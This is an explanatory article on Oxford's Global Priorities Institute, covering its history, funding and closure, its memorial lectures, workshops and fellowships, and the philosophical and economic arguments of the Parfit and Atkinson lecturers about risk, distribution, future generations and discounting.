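# The Global Priorities Institute's memorial lectures, workshops and early-career programmes

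## What was the Global Priorities Institute, and why did it run lectures, workshops and fellowships?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from January 2018 to July 2025. Its philosophers and economists, and in later years some psychologists, studied how a person or organisation with limited resources could do the most good. They also worked hard to get academics elsewhere to study this, so GPI ran two annual lecture series, regular research workshops and a summer programme for people early in their careers. According to the history on its website, universities had relatively neglected many of GPI's questions when it began, and it held 20 academic workshops over seven years.

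### The ideas behind the institute

Global priorities research is the academic study, mainly in philosophy and economics, of how to do the most good with limited resources. "Good" is meant impartially, so a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. A typical question is whether a donor does more good by funding health care in poor countries or by lowering the chance of a global catastrophe. Much of the interest in such questions comes from effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and pursue the most effective ways of helping others.

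Longtermism is, roughly, the view that the best opportunities to do good lie in influencing the very long-run future. GPI's philosophers also worked with a stricter thesis, strong longtermism, which the institute set out in its report on the 2018–19 academic year. According to this thesis, in a wide range of decisions, the option that is best given what one can know beforehand is one of the few with the best prospects for the very long run. If that is right, people can often ignore the short-run effects of their actions.

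Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Longtermists care about it so much largely because of its implications for expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Tyler John and William MacAskill, in a paper that the Global Priorities Institute included in its January 2022 update, estimated that future people will very probably outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. At a cautious thousand to one, the 8 billion people alive today would be followed by 8 trillion more. A project that cuts the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million would then have an expected effect of 8 million lives. That is 800 times the effect of a health programme certain to save 10,000 people, even though the project will almost surely change nothing.

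The result depends heavily on the assumed reduction in risk, though. If the true reduction is one in a billion, the expected effect drops to 8,000 lives and the health programme does more good, and nobody can measure probabilities that small. One of GPI's early working papers examines the objection that far-future effects are so hard to predict that decisions should rest on short-run effects. Another problem is what philosophers call fanaticism, which is letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff settle a decision. GPI put fanaticism on its list of research topics in 2018, and acknowledged that the usual arguments for reducing existential risk sometimes seem to support it.

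Risk aversion can be a reason for or against working on extinction risk, depending on what a person wants to avoid. Hilary Greaves, GPI's founding director, explained why in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (2018). People who want to be sure of personally making a difference should avoid this work, because one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of changing the outcome. But anyone whose priority is avoiding terrible outcomes for the world has more reason than most to do it.

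### Founding, leadership and money

GPI published a first research agenda at the end of 2017 and became an institute of the University of Oxford in January 2018. The university announced its opening on 6 April in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018). The institute was part of the Faculty of Philosophy and worked closely with the Department of Economics. Greaves, a philosophy professor who had moved from the philosophy of physics to ethics, said in the university's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* that the institute's purpose was to do research that would help policymakers and private donors choose where to direct their efforts. MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen, both Oxford philosophers, held two of the other core posts.

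Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves as director in 2023. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she credited Greaves's years with creating a community of academics interested in global priorities research, and said she wanted to build on that achievement.

Three donors provided GPI's initial funding. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a close interest in effective altruism, reported awarding £2,410,953 over five years, including a supplement from August 2019. It expected the money to cover three early-career research fellows, two operations staff and a bigger office, as well as visiting researchers and seminars, so outreach was in the budget from the beginning. Luke Ding, a financier, committed over £1 million, which secured the posts of Greaves, MacAskill and Mogensen, and the investor Shamil Chandaria committed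 another £1 million. By late 2019 GPI reported £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors.

Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,298,715 in 2020, and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, published a later award of £2,391,333 over four years. Open Philanthropy added £2,065,000 in February 2023 and then announced two more grants totalling £2,395,000. Including the first award but not a grant of August 2022, the total is about $15 million at the exchange rates of the time. Open Philanthropy's stated reason for the funding changed from supporting effective altruism in 2018 to reducing global catastrophic risks in 2023. All of the funding was for general or operational support, so the cost of the lectures and fellowships cannot be calculated from these amounts.

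### How longtermism became the focus

In its launch announcement, GPI promised work on animal sentience, donor collaboration and moral uncertainty (how to act when unsure which moral view is correct), but did not mention longtermism by name. During 2018 it tried out a wider set of topics in working groups. Researchers brainstormed each topic, ranked possible papers, and gave priority to the most promising. One test was whether a paper would engage other academics. The topics included longtermism, attitudes to risk, the indirect effects of charity, coordination between donors, and how catastrophic risks from new technologies should change the theory of economic growth.

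By the end of that year GPI had settled on longtermism as its main focus. In 2018–19 every researcher had at least one project centrally related to it, and the institute put out 13 working papers, most of them on longtermism. Not all of them supported it. One is an argument that even if the best thing to do is whatever is best for the far future, people are not therefore obliged to do it.

GPI later broadened its focus. In 2020–21 it ran a year-long pilot on politics and institutions, and by the time it closed, its publication list had sections on risks from artificial intelligence, digital minds and animal welfare.

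### Why GPI wanted other academics involved

In November 2018 GPI stated its aim as "to found global priorities research as an academic field", so that policymakers and intergovernmental bodies could draw on it. A field needs researchers in many universities, and few people were doing this work. *Global priorities research*, an undated page by Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving, estimates that probably fewer than 300 people work directly on the subject. GPI had 15 full-time researchers at the start of 2022, after four years of growth.

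So the institute set out to get more good research of this kind done at other universities as well as by its own staff, as it wrote in its 2018–19 report. It looked for scholars with related interests who might be willing to shift their focus. For example, an economist who works on discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight than present ones, could easily move on to asking how much to spend on preventing extinction.

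The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) explained its reasoning most fully in a guide to choosing research projects, written for fellowship applicants. It argued that a paper can do good directly, by reaching people who make decisions, or by inspiring other academics to take up an important question. Academic prestige matters a great deal for inspiring academics but does not in itself matter for reaching decision-makers, so GPI judged each project on the two counts separately. A survey article or an encyclopedia entry might contain few new ideas and still be worth writing if it drew people to the subject. The same reasoning probably explains why GPI chose established outside professors to give the memorial lectures, although GPI did not say so.

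According to the guide, GPI also wanted work on the questions that mattered most to someone trying to do good, rather than more papers for their own sake. Large literatures on population ethics, forecasting and decision theory already existed, and an excellent addition to one of them would not normally be a high priority for GPI. This helps to explain why its summer programme page particularly encouraged visitors to explore new projects, whereas most research visits let academics continue their existing work.

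Recruitment was the other motive. In its 2018–19 report, GPI described its workshops and summer programme as part of its "hiring pipeline". The need was greatest in economics. Philosophers had founded the institute, and all its researchers with doctorates were still philosophers in 2019; the first two full-time postdoctoral economists joined in autumn 2020. GPI told applicants to the summer programme that it was especially interested in people who might move into the field for the longer term, at GPI or in academic posts elsewhere. The two aims mostly fit together, but they can compete, because an institute that hires its most promising visitor increases its own output while another university may lose the one person who would have worked on the subject there.

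It is somewhat unclear what GPI was inviting academics to join. In 2018 Wiblin and Harris, who produce a podcast for the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described the institute's mission as developing "the effective altruism movement within academia". GPI tended to speak of questions and a field instead. In its guide for applicants, it distinguished research for people already committed to doing the most good from research meant to increase their number, and said it focused mainly on the former. But GPI had close links to the movement. In its January 2022 update, it worried about becoming too "ivory-tower" and losing touch with practitioners of effective altruism, who also played an important part in its hiring. Still, academics could attend a workshop or give a lecture without sharing the movement's outlook.

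### The programmes and their names

GPI and the university aimed the two lecture series at different disciplines. *The Parfit Memorial Lectures* (University of Oxford) gives the purpose of the philosophy series as "to encourage research among academic philosophers" on topics related to global priorities research. *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2024* (Global Priorities Institute, 2024) describes the purpose of the economics series in almost the same words, with economists in place of philosophers. GPI set up the economics series with the Department of Economics in 2018.

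Derek Parfit was an Oxford moral philosopher who made the non-identity problem famous. The problem arises because small changes in timing alter who comes to exist. Wiblin and Harris give the example of a customer who goes back to a café counter for a missing dollar. This delays the people in the queue and eventually a couple, who conceive a moment later than they would have and so have a different child. Large policies change who is born across whole generations. People born into a depleted world cannot complain that a better policy would have made them better off, since under that policy they would never have existed. It is then hard to explain whether the depletion was wrong, and why. Any argument about duties to the far future has to deal with this problem, which makes Parfit an obvious name for the lecture series.

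Atkinson is a less obvious namesake. Sir Tony Atkinson (1944–2017) was an economist who chaired a World Bank commission on global poverty. The Dan David Prize's *Sir Anthony B. Atkinson* describes him as one of the leading scholars of poverty and inequality. He was Warden of Nuffield College, Oxford, from 1994 to 2005, according to the Atkinson Conference, a meeting on inequality also named after him. GPI and the university presented both lecture series as memorials and gave no further reason for the names. Atkinson's interest in social justice and the design of public policy is a plausible link to an institute that wanted its research to guide decisions, but he mostly studied people alive now.

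The Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research brought GPI's staff together with outside academics for two or three days to present unfinished work. The summer programme began in 2018 as a scheme for research visitors and became the Early Career Conference Programme (ECCP). Its participants were doctoral students, postdocs and junior faculty, who worked on a project under a GPI supervisor and presented it at a closing conference. GPI ran the programme closely with the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which paid stipends to fellows of its own. The two schemes merged into a four-week Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship, which first ran from 12 June to 7 July 2023, according to PhilEvents' *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*. GPI also administered scholarships for Oxford graduate students, again named after Parfit and Atkinson, and awarded them from 2019 to 2023,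 according to its *Current job openings*.

### Closure

GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It announced the date on its history page without giving a reason, and neither the institute nor the university appears to have explained the closure elsewhere.

The Future of Humanity Institute, an older centre for the study of existential risk in the same faculty, shut in 2024. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down*, it blamed "administrative headwinds" and a freeze on fundraising and hiring that the Faculty of Philosophy imposed from 2020. GPI's case looks different, at least in the early years of that freeze, because it hired four postdocs in autumn 2020 and three more between August 2021 and January 2022.

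Two of the programmes have continued since the institute closed. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics at the university, now runs the Parfit lectures. Its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) describes the series as "biannual", which presumably means every two years, since the latest lecture it reports is from June 2025. The workshops also continue, and PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* gives details of the 2026 meeting. The last recorded plan for the summer fellowship is the one the Global Priorities Institute published for 2025, after a year without a programme.

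| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPI opens in January; the first Atkinson lecture and the first summer visitor programme take place | Global Priorities Institute |
| 2019 | Lara Buchak gives the first Parfit lecture on 23 May | University of Oxford |
| 2020 | GPI moves its workshops online, starting in December | Global Priorities Institute |
| 2021 | Both memorial lectures take place online | Global Priorities Institute |
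| 2022 | The ECCP runs for the last time under that name | Global Priorities Institute |
| 2023 | The merged Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship begins in June | PhilEvents |
| 2024 | GPI holds no fellowship programme | Global Priorities Institute |
| 2025 | GPI closes at the end of July | Global Priorities Institute |
| 2026 | The 16th Oxford Workshop meets on 23–24 June | PhilEvents |

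## What did the Parfit lecturers argue?

Six philosophers gave Parfit Memorial Lectures between 2019 and 2025. They spoke about how donors should treat risk, how much priority the worse off should get, whether future people count equally, and whether anyone has a duty to create happy lives. The case for longtermism depends on particular answers to these questions, and several speakers cast doubt on those answers. None of the abstracts for 2019 to 2024 on the University of Oxford's page for the series mentions AI.

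| Date | Lecturer | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2019 | Lara Buchak, University of California, Berkeley | Should effective altruism focus on global health or existential threats? |
| 14 June 2021 | Orri Stefánsson, Stockholm University | Should welfare equality be a global priority? |
| 16 June 2022 | Jeffrey Sanford Russell, University of Southern California | Problems for Impartiality |
| 13 June 2023 | Katie Steele, Australian National University | Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation |
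| 12 June 2024 | Theron Pummer, University of St Andrews | Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem |
| 16 June 2025 | Jacob Nebel, Princeton University | The Procreation Asymmetry: Some Puzzles |

### Risk, global health and existential threats

Buchak's lecture bears most directly on where to give money (full transcript in Global Priorities Institute, 2019). She began with a gamble that pays 1, 2 or 3 units of utility (a measure of how good an outcome is), each with a probability of one third. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the gamble is worth its expected utility, which is 2.

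Buchak redescribed the same gamble as 1 unit for certain, a two-thirds chance of a second, and a one-third chance of a third. The standard theory weights each unit by its probability, so the gamble is worth 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2 units. She thinks rationality does not require those weights, and that someone who cares most about the worse cases can reasonably give less weight to units they would get only in the better ones.

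Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, therefore adds a risk function, r, which converts each probability into a weight. For three outcomes ranked from worst to best, the value of a gamble is:

worst outcome + r(chance of at least the middle outcome) × (middle − worst) + r(chance of the best outcome) × (best − middle)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². The gamble is then worth 1 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 14/9, or about 1.56, so that person would swap the gamble for a sure 1.6 units.

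This function shrinks small probabilities by the largest proportion. A sure benefit of 1 unit and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 units, with nothing otherwise, both have an expected utility of 1, but with r(p) = p² the gamble is worth only 0.001. This looks like a strong argument for global health and against trying to change the very long-run future.

The world is already risky, which complicates the argument. Buchak distinguished two kinds of programme aimed at existential outcomes. What she called existential insurance reduces a small chance of catastrophe, such as nuclear war, or makes the catastrophe less bad. An existential lottery ticket raises a small chance of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies. In her example, a catastrophe has a utility of −200, and a health programme adds 2 units whatever happens. The insurance replaces a 1% chance of catastrophe with a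 1% chance of an ordinary future, and the lottery ticket replaces a 1% chance of an ordinary future with a 1% chance of a wonderful one.

The results are easy to calculate if an ordinary future has a utility of 0, a wonderful future has a utility of 200, and a catastrophe and a wonderful future each start with a probability of 5%.

| Programme | Gain in expected utility | Gain with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
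| Existential insurance | 2 | 3.82 |
| Health programme | 2 | 2 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 2 | 0.22 |

A cautious person would rank the insurance highest because all of its benefit falls in the worst case, which they weight most heavily. A risk-seeking person would rank the programmes in the opposite order.

However, donors rarely know the probabilities. The insurance might reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0% or by 2%, so its expected gain is between 0 and 4 units. Buchak used a rule that takes a weighted average of the most pessimistic and most optimistic values. An uncertainty-neutral donor weights them equally and values the insurance at 2 units, as before. An uncertainty-averse donor who puts three quarters of the weight on the pessimistic value values it at only 1 unit and prefers the health programme. Someone who dislikes both risk and uncertainty could therefore choose either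 option, depending on which attitude is stronger.

Buchak used the example of a basketball injury to consider which attitudes donors should have. A player hurts his shoulder, and an acquaintance doesn't know whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would slightly ease a pulled muscle. The player could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thought the acquaintance should use ice. If heat causes pain, the player can complain that someone took a risk he never agreed to. He would have a much weaker complaint if the acquaintance used ice and didn't gamble on his behalf.

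From this she drew the general principle that people choosing for others whose attitudes to risk are unknown should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Nobody can ask future people what risks they would accept, and there may be a great many of them, so decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. She found no similar asymmetry for unknown probabilities, since people can complain about too much pessimism as well as too much optimism. She tentatively concluded that donors should avoid risk but be neutral about uncertainty.

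At equal expected utility, existential insurance ranks above global health, which ranks above the lottery ticket. Buchak did not recommend the insurance outright, because real programmes differ in expected utility. In the example above, a health programme that added 4 units in every case would rank above the insurance.

She was more guarded in print. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) kept the analysis of the different attitudes but left open whether donors should use their own attitudes, those of the people they are trying to help, or an objective standard. If expected utilities are equal, attitudes to risk alone can never put global health first, since cautious donors prefer the insurance and adventurous ones prefer the lottery ticket. The case for global health must rest on a higher expected utility or a dislike of unknown probabilities.

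Her conclusion about extinction also depends on extinction being among the worst possible outcomes. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, while survival has a 90% chance of 20 and a 10% chance of −100, because some possible futures contain enormous suffering. The expected utility of survival is 8. Weighted for risk with r(p) = p², it is −100 + 0.81 × 120 = −2.8, so a cautious chooser would prefer extinction. Most people would think this result is wrong, but it is not obvious whether the mistake is in the risk function, the values of the outcomes, or the idea that people should always choose the best gamble.

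### Is caution a moral reason?

Buchak's theory also gives cautious donors a reason to split their money. Suppose each dollar given to either of two charities does 1 or 3 units of good, with even odds, and the charities' outcomes are independent. Two dollars have an expected value of 4 units however the donor divides them. With r(p) = p², giving both to one charity is worth 3, while giving one to each is worth 3.25. The advantage can disappear if other donors have already spread their money, because the total effect is what matters.

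Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejected this use of risk aversion. Against Buchak's earlier work, he argued that choosing for others differs from choosing for oneself, and that people choosing for others should maximise expected welfare. Buchak also thinks the two kinds of choice differ, but she concludes that people should be more careful with other people's welfare than with their own.

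Steele (2023), in the lecture *Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation*, did not fully side with either of them. She argued that risk aversion, as people ordinarily understand it, is not a convincing moral reason for choice. If "caution" just means valuing the consequences correctly, it is a moral reason, but a trivial one. She proposed that caution instead depends on measuring an action's gains and losses against a benchmark, an outcome worth aspiring to.

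A simple view of this type would give losses below the benchmark double weight. If the benchmark is 2, the gamble on 1, 2 or 3 units is worse than a sure 2, because the possible loss outweighs the equally likely gain. If the benchmark is 0, every outcome is a gain, so there is no reason for caution. Buchak's cautious risk function lowers the value of the gamble in both cases.

The shoulder injury case does not settle the disagreement, because heat is the only treatment that could leave the player worse off than he already is. People may be reluctant to use it because they treat his present condition as a benchmark, rather than because they prefer safer gambles in general. A better test would be a case in which every outcome improves on the present but one option is more variable. Buchak's principle would still favour the less variable option, while a benchmark view would favour it only if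 some outcomes fell short of the benchmark.

Buchak has continued to work on the problem, arguing in the abstract of a talk for July 2026 that taking a risk for another person is tightly connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people (Buchak 2026).

### How much priority should the worse off get?

The second Parfit lecture was about how welfare should be distributed across people. GPI held no Parfit lecture in 2020, presumably because of the pandemic, and Greaves introduced the June 2021 lecture as the second in the series. In *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, Stefánsson (2021) discussed the main alternatives to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Prioritarians give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. The moderate egalitarians he considered also favour the worse off, but their reason is that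 these people are worse off than others.

Both views seem to offer a sensible compromise between ignoring inequality and caring only about the worst off. Stefánsson's objection came from a paper with Jacob Nebel, who gave the 2025 lecture. *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2022) starts from a modest preference for two people having 50 units of welfare each over one having 49.1 and the other 51. The equal outcome has only 0.1 units less in total. But a prioritarian who makes the same choice at every level of welfare must also refuse to let half of a population lose 8 units each, no matter how much the other half would gain.

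The reasoning is easier to follow with a slightly stronger preference. Suppose a prioritarian always refuses to take half a unit from one of two equally well-off people in order to give the other a whole unit.

1. At level 100, the unit from 100 to 101 must count for less than the half unit from 99.5 to 100. Let v stand for the moral value of that half unit.
2. At level 101, the unit from 101 to 102 must count for less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101. Prioritarians never let a benefit count for more at a higher level, so that half unit is worth at most half of the whole unit from 100 to 101. The unit from 101 to 102 is therefore worth less than v/2.
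3. The next unit is worth less than v/4, the one after that less than v/8, and so on. An unlimited gain is worth less than v + v/2 + v/4 + …, which is 2v.
4. A loss of one whole unit, from 100 to 99, costs at least 2v. No gain to one person can make up for it.

Prioritarians cannot fully avoid this problem by replying that equality stops mattering once everyone is well off. Suppose someone refuses to take 0.75 units from one person to give another 1 unit, but only at levels up to 100. Nebel and Stefánsson showed that this person must still prefer a world where everyone has 75 units to one where half have 55 and half have 1.67 million. Egalitarians face similar dilemmas.

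In the lecture, Stefánsson applied this to future generations. If one generation could give up less than 10% of its welfare to bring a later generation the largest possible gain, most people would think that outcome better, at least if the earlier generation remained comfortable. He showed that prioritarians who agree, and who use the common Atkinson formula, must give up some mild judgements about equality. Assuming that welfare rises in step with income, they cannot prefer two people having £20,000 each to one having £20,200 and the other £19,820, even though the unequal total is only £20 higher.

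That leaves three options: give almost no priority to the worse off when little is at stake, give them extreme priority when a lot is at stake, or reject both theories. Stefánsson suspected that many effective altruists would dislike extreme priority, because they want some people to reach very high levels of welfare in the future. But he did not present the result as support for utilitarianism. A similar dilemma undermines the common utilitarian argument that unequal wealth is bad because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

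### Do future people count equally?

Stefánsson left open whether future welfare should count for less. Russell (2022) took up that question in *Problems for Impartiality* and argued against a principle that Parfit had defended. The Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2022* (2022) advertised the lecture as "Problems for Intergenerational Equity". Intergenerational equity is roughly the principle that benefits to future generations count as much as benefits to people alive today. Longtermists rely on it whenever they appeal to the number of future people.

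Russell's first problem concerns two planets with a store of dangerous material that will eventually decay and cause suffering. If the inhabitants leave it alone, there is a 1/3 chance that the first generation on both planets will suffer, a 2/9 chance that the next two generations will, a 4/27 chance that the next four will, and so on without end. Burying the material would save one planet, chosen at random, but the suffering on the other would come later and last twice as long.

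Judged by how things might turn out, burying achieves nothing. Where one generation on two planets would have suffered, two generations on one planet will suffer instead. The number of victims is the same in every case, and if time and place don't matter, so is the badness. But each generation's own prospects look quite different:

| Generation | Risk of suffering if left alone | Risk if buried |
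|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 4–7 | 4/27 | 1/9 |

The pattern continues forever, so burying the material reduces the risk for everyone who will ever live. Three plausible principles conflict in this case, so at least one must be false: equal numbers of equally well-off people count equally wherever and whenever they live; two options that are sure to turn out equally well are equally good; and an option that gives everyone better prospects is better.

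The paradox depends on the future having no fixed end, because burying keeps passing the risk to later people, and a last generation would have to bear more of it. Russell replied that the future might be infinite, and that some of the problems he raised also arise if it is finite but of unknown length.

Another of his problems extends the fanaticism objection. Impartiality makes it hard to avoid preferring a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of an everlasting utopia to a guaranteed utopia that lasts a trillion trillion years. Longtermists sometimes say that effects in the next thousand years are little more than tiebreakers. By similar reasoning, every finite effect would be a tiebreaker, and donors would have to compare charities by their chances of producing something infinitely good. Russell doubted that anybody could estimate those chances.

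Discounting future people's welfare avoids both problems, though Parfit called it outrageous. Russell suggested that a minuscule discount rate might be enough. People living a billion years from now would then still count almost as much as people today, and longtermism could be defended on different grounds. He ended by saying he did not know whether impartiality or longtermism was true.

### Is there a duty to create happy people?

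The last two lecturers asked what people owe to those who might never exist. Pummer discussed Parfit's non-identity problem, using climate change as his example, according to the University of Oxford's abstract. If governments cut carbon emissions sharply, then after a century or so probably none of the people who would have lived in the hotter world would exist, so high emissions may make no particular person worse off.

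Pummer's solution was to distinguish reasons that can make an act morally required from reasons that can only justify it. He argued that people can be required to raise the quality of future lives insofar as this reduces suffering, even if it benefits no particular person, but are never required to do so merely to increase happiness. Suppose that under current policy future people would each have 50 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. On Pummer's view, people could be required to choose a policy that instead led to different people with 50 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, but not one that led to different people with 65 of happiness and 20 of suffering, even though happiness would exceed suffering by 45 units in both cases.

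On this view, the happiness of future people can never by itself create a duty to bring them into existence. This weakens a familiar argument for preventing extinction, which counts the trillions of happy lives that would be lost. Those lives may still have value. Their happiness can presumably justify creating them despite the suffering that any life contains, which would explain how Pummer avoids concluding that having children is always wrong.

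His solution also captures the procreation asymmetry. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defended a standard version, on which there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Nebel (2025) defended a weaker version. According to the abstract, creating happy people is good, but no one has to do it.

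The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2025) confirms the final title, "The Procreation Asymmetry: Some Puzzles". The institute and GPI hosted the lecture together about six weeks before GPI closed. The institute does not appear to have held another since, and on a two-year cycle the next would be due in 2027.

Heller (2025), in *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, summarised the main puzzle, which involves a woman named Ann and a group of possible people all named Bob. These numbers fit the structure of the case, with ten Bobs:

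| Option | Ann's welfare | Each Bob's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | does not exist | 5 |
| Unequal Big | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| Equal Big | 5 | 5 | 55 |

Unequal Big seems wrong when Equal Big is available, because it makes ten people much worse off so that one can be slightly better off. Yet Unequal Big seems at least as acceptable as Small, since Ann gains and the Bobs get lives worth living. So if Unequal Big is wrong, Small must be wrong too. Equal Big is then the only permissible option, which means someone has a duty to create ten happy people.

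Nebel answered that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. As a starting point, he proposed that an act wrongs a person if it leaves them worse off than some option that is better overall, unless the only way to make them better off would wrong someone else whom the original act did not. Unequal Big wrongs the Bobs, who would have 5 units each under Equal Big. Small does not wrong the Bobs, because they never exist. Nor does it wrong Ann, because she would be better off only under Unequal Big, which wrongs the Bobs. Small and Equal Big are therefore both permissible, and the mistake was to assume that adding happy people and making Ann better off can never turn a permissible choice into a wrong one.

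These rules have strange results. If Equal Big were not available, choosing Unequal Big would wrong nobody, while choosing Small would wrong Ann by denying her the extra unit. The chooser would then have to create the Bobs for Ann's sake, but would be free not to if Equal Big became available. The non-identity problem is also harder for Nebel than for Pummer. If high emissions leave no particular person worse off, they wrong nobody under the rules Heller reported and so seem permissible. Pummer can object to the extra suffering whoever experiences it, while Nebel would need a broader account of wronging someone.

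## What did the Atkinson lecturers argue, and when did AI enter?

Seven economists gave Atkinson Memorial Lectures between 2018 and 2025. The first lecturer described AI as a danger that could mostly be dealt with later. The 2021 lecturer discussed it as one possible source of faster growth, and the 2024 and 2025 lecturers made it their main subject. There is no sign of a lecture in 2020, and GPI held no Parfit lecture that year.

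| Date | Lecturer | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2018 | Yew-Kwang Ng, Nanyang Technological University | Global Extinction and Animal Welfare (title of the resulting paper) |
| 11 June 2019 | Marc Fleurbaey, Princeton University | Valuing (far) future generations |
| 17 June 2021 | Chad Jones, Stanford University | The past and future of economic growth |
| 13 June 2022 | Ingela Alger, Toulouse School of Economics | Evolutionary foundations of morality and altruism |
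| 9 June 2023 | Christian Gollier, Toulouse School of Economics | The economics of discounting and carbon valuation under deep uncertainties |
| 16 May 2024 | Daron Acemoglu, MIT | Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI |
| 18 June 2025 | Jeffrey Ely, Northwestern University | Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence |

### Extinction and animal suffering

Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, proposed two priorities for effective altruists: preventing extinction and reducing animal suffering. He began his case for the first with the number of future lives at stake, which one estimate put at 500 trillion. He added that those lives could be far better than ours, thanks to technologies such as brain stimulation and genetic engineering.

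Ng's most useful point was that the risk of extinction can justify spending either less or more on the future, depending on the kind of risk. A homeowner threatened by a bushfire has less reason to redecorate but more reason to clear the brush around the house. Similarly, risks that nobody can control make sacrifices for future people less worthwhile, because those people may never exist, while risks that people create can make it more worthwhile to spend money on reducing them. Ng thought most economists missed this because they took the chance of extinction as given.

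Ng applied this to climate change. If environmental protection cut economic growth from 1.5% to 1.4% a year, people 300 years from now would be about 65 times as rich as we are instead of 87 times. He thought this a small loss to accept for making it more likely that they would exist at all. However, the comparison leaves out how much environmental protection would reduce the risk of extinction, and he accepted that imminent extinction from climate change was very unlikely.

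Ng's argument about animals doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, because he was virtually certain that people could greatly reduce animal suffering while losing little themselves. If every jockey stopped using a whip, for example, all the horses would slow down about equally and the races would be just as good. Requiring larger cages for chickens would raise prices, but farmers would lose little because competition already keeps their long-run profits at an average level. Farmers who compete with imports from countries without such rules could still lose money. Consumers in rich countries might benefit from eating less meat.

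Ng listed superintelligence among the most worrying man-made risks, along with nuclear war and climate change, but doubted that it should be a priority. In 2018 he thought machines were far from being able to improve themselves, and compared the intelligence of a chess program to that of a hand calculator. He also suspected that only something with a conscious mind can have real goals, and expected AI to take at least many centuries to develop feelings. He thought it might count as progress if conscious machines eventually replaced humans and had better lives. He suggested leaving the problem largely for later, because premature regulation could sacrifice large benefits.

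This argument depends less on consciousness than it seems to. Ng conceded that a machine without feelings could still pursue a harmful target, as a guided missile does, but he expected people to handle such failures more easily. He was also stricter about climate change, and considered even a 0.005% chance of excessive warming unacceptable.

### How much is the far future worth today?

Economists usually discount future benefits, which makes benefits centuries away worth very little now. Ng calculated that at a discount rate of 5% a year, an income of $10,000 a year that starts in 200 years and never ends is worth $11.56 today. He accepted rates of this size for income but not for welfare, which he thought people should discount only for the small chance that the future never happens.

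Fleurbaey used a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how much the discount rate matters for climate policy (transcript from the Global Priorities Institute). Without discounting, the benefits of reaching zero emissions by 2030 far exceed the costs. The benefits are much smaller at 1.5%, almost vanish at the 4.5% that Nordhaus favoured, and are too small to see on the graph at 7%, the rate the US government preferred at the time.

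Fleurbaey thought market interest rates were a poor guide, because people mostly save for their own old age rather than for distant descendants. The main reason to discount is that future people will probably be richer. The Ramsey formula expresses this as:

discount rate = pure time preference + inequality aversion × growth rate

Pure time preference is extra weight given to welfare just because it comes sooner. Inequality aversion measures how quickly the weight on an extra pound falls as its recipient gets richer. If inequality aversion is 2, an extra pound for someone 1% richer gets about 2% less weight. With no pure time preference and 2% growth, the discount rate is then 4%. But if incomes shrink by 1% a year, the rate is −2%, and a pound for future people counts for more than a pound today.

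The value set on carbon emissions should ideally equal the discounted damage they cause, but nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over centuries. Gollier (2023) addressed this problem in *The economics of discounting and carbon valuation under deep uncertainties*. A month later, Gollier (2023) argued in *Measuring the Social Cost of Carbon under Uncertainty* that such deep uncertainty supports a discount rate below 4%.

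For example, at a discount rate of 4%, €1 million in 200 years is worth about €390 today, while at 1% it is worth about €137,000. If the two rates are equally likely, the average value is about €68,500, which corresponds to a single rate of about 1.35%. This is close to the lower rate because the money matters most if growth has been slow and people are still fairly poor. Over 20 years, the same averaging gives a rate of about 2.3%, so uncertainty about the rate matters more over longer periods. The effect is weaker if climate damage grows with income, since much of the damage would then affect people who could afford it.

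Fleurbaey also questioned the focus on extinction. He defined a catastrophe by how badly people suffer, and pointed out that about 600 million people already live in severe poverty. Greaves objected that the number of future people affected could be far larger, and Fleurbaey agreed that the numbers matter. His group at Princeton had found that if climate change hurts the poor most, even Nordhaus's discount rate justifies action as urgent as a much lower rate would justify.

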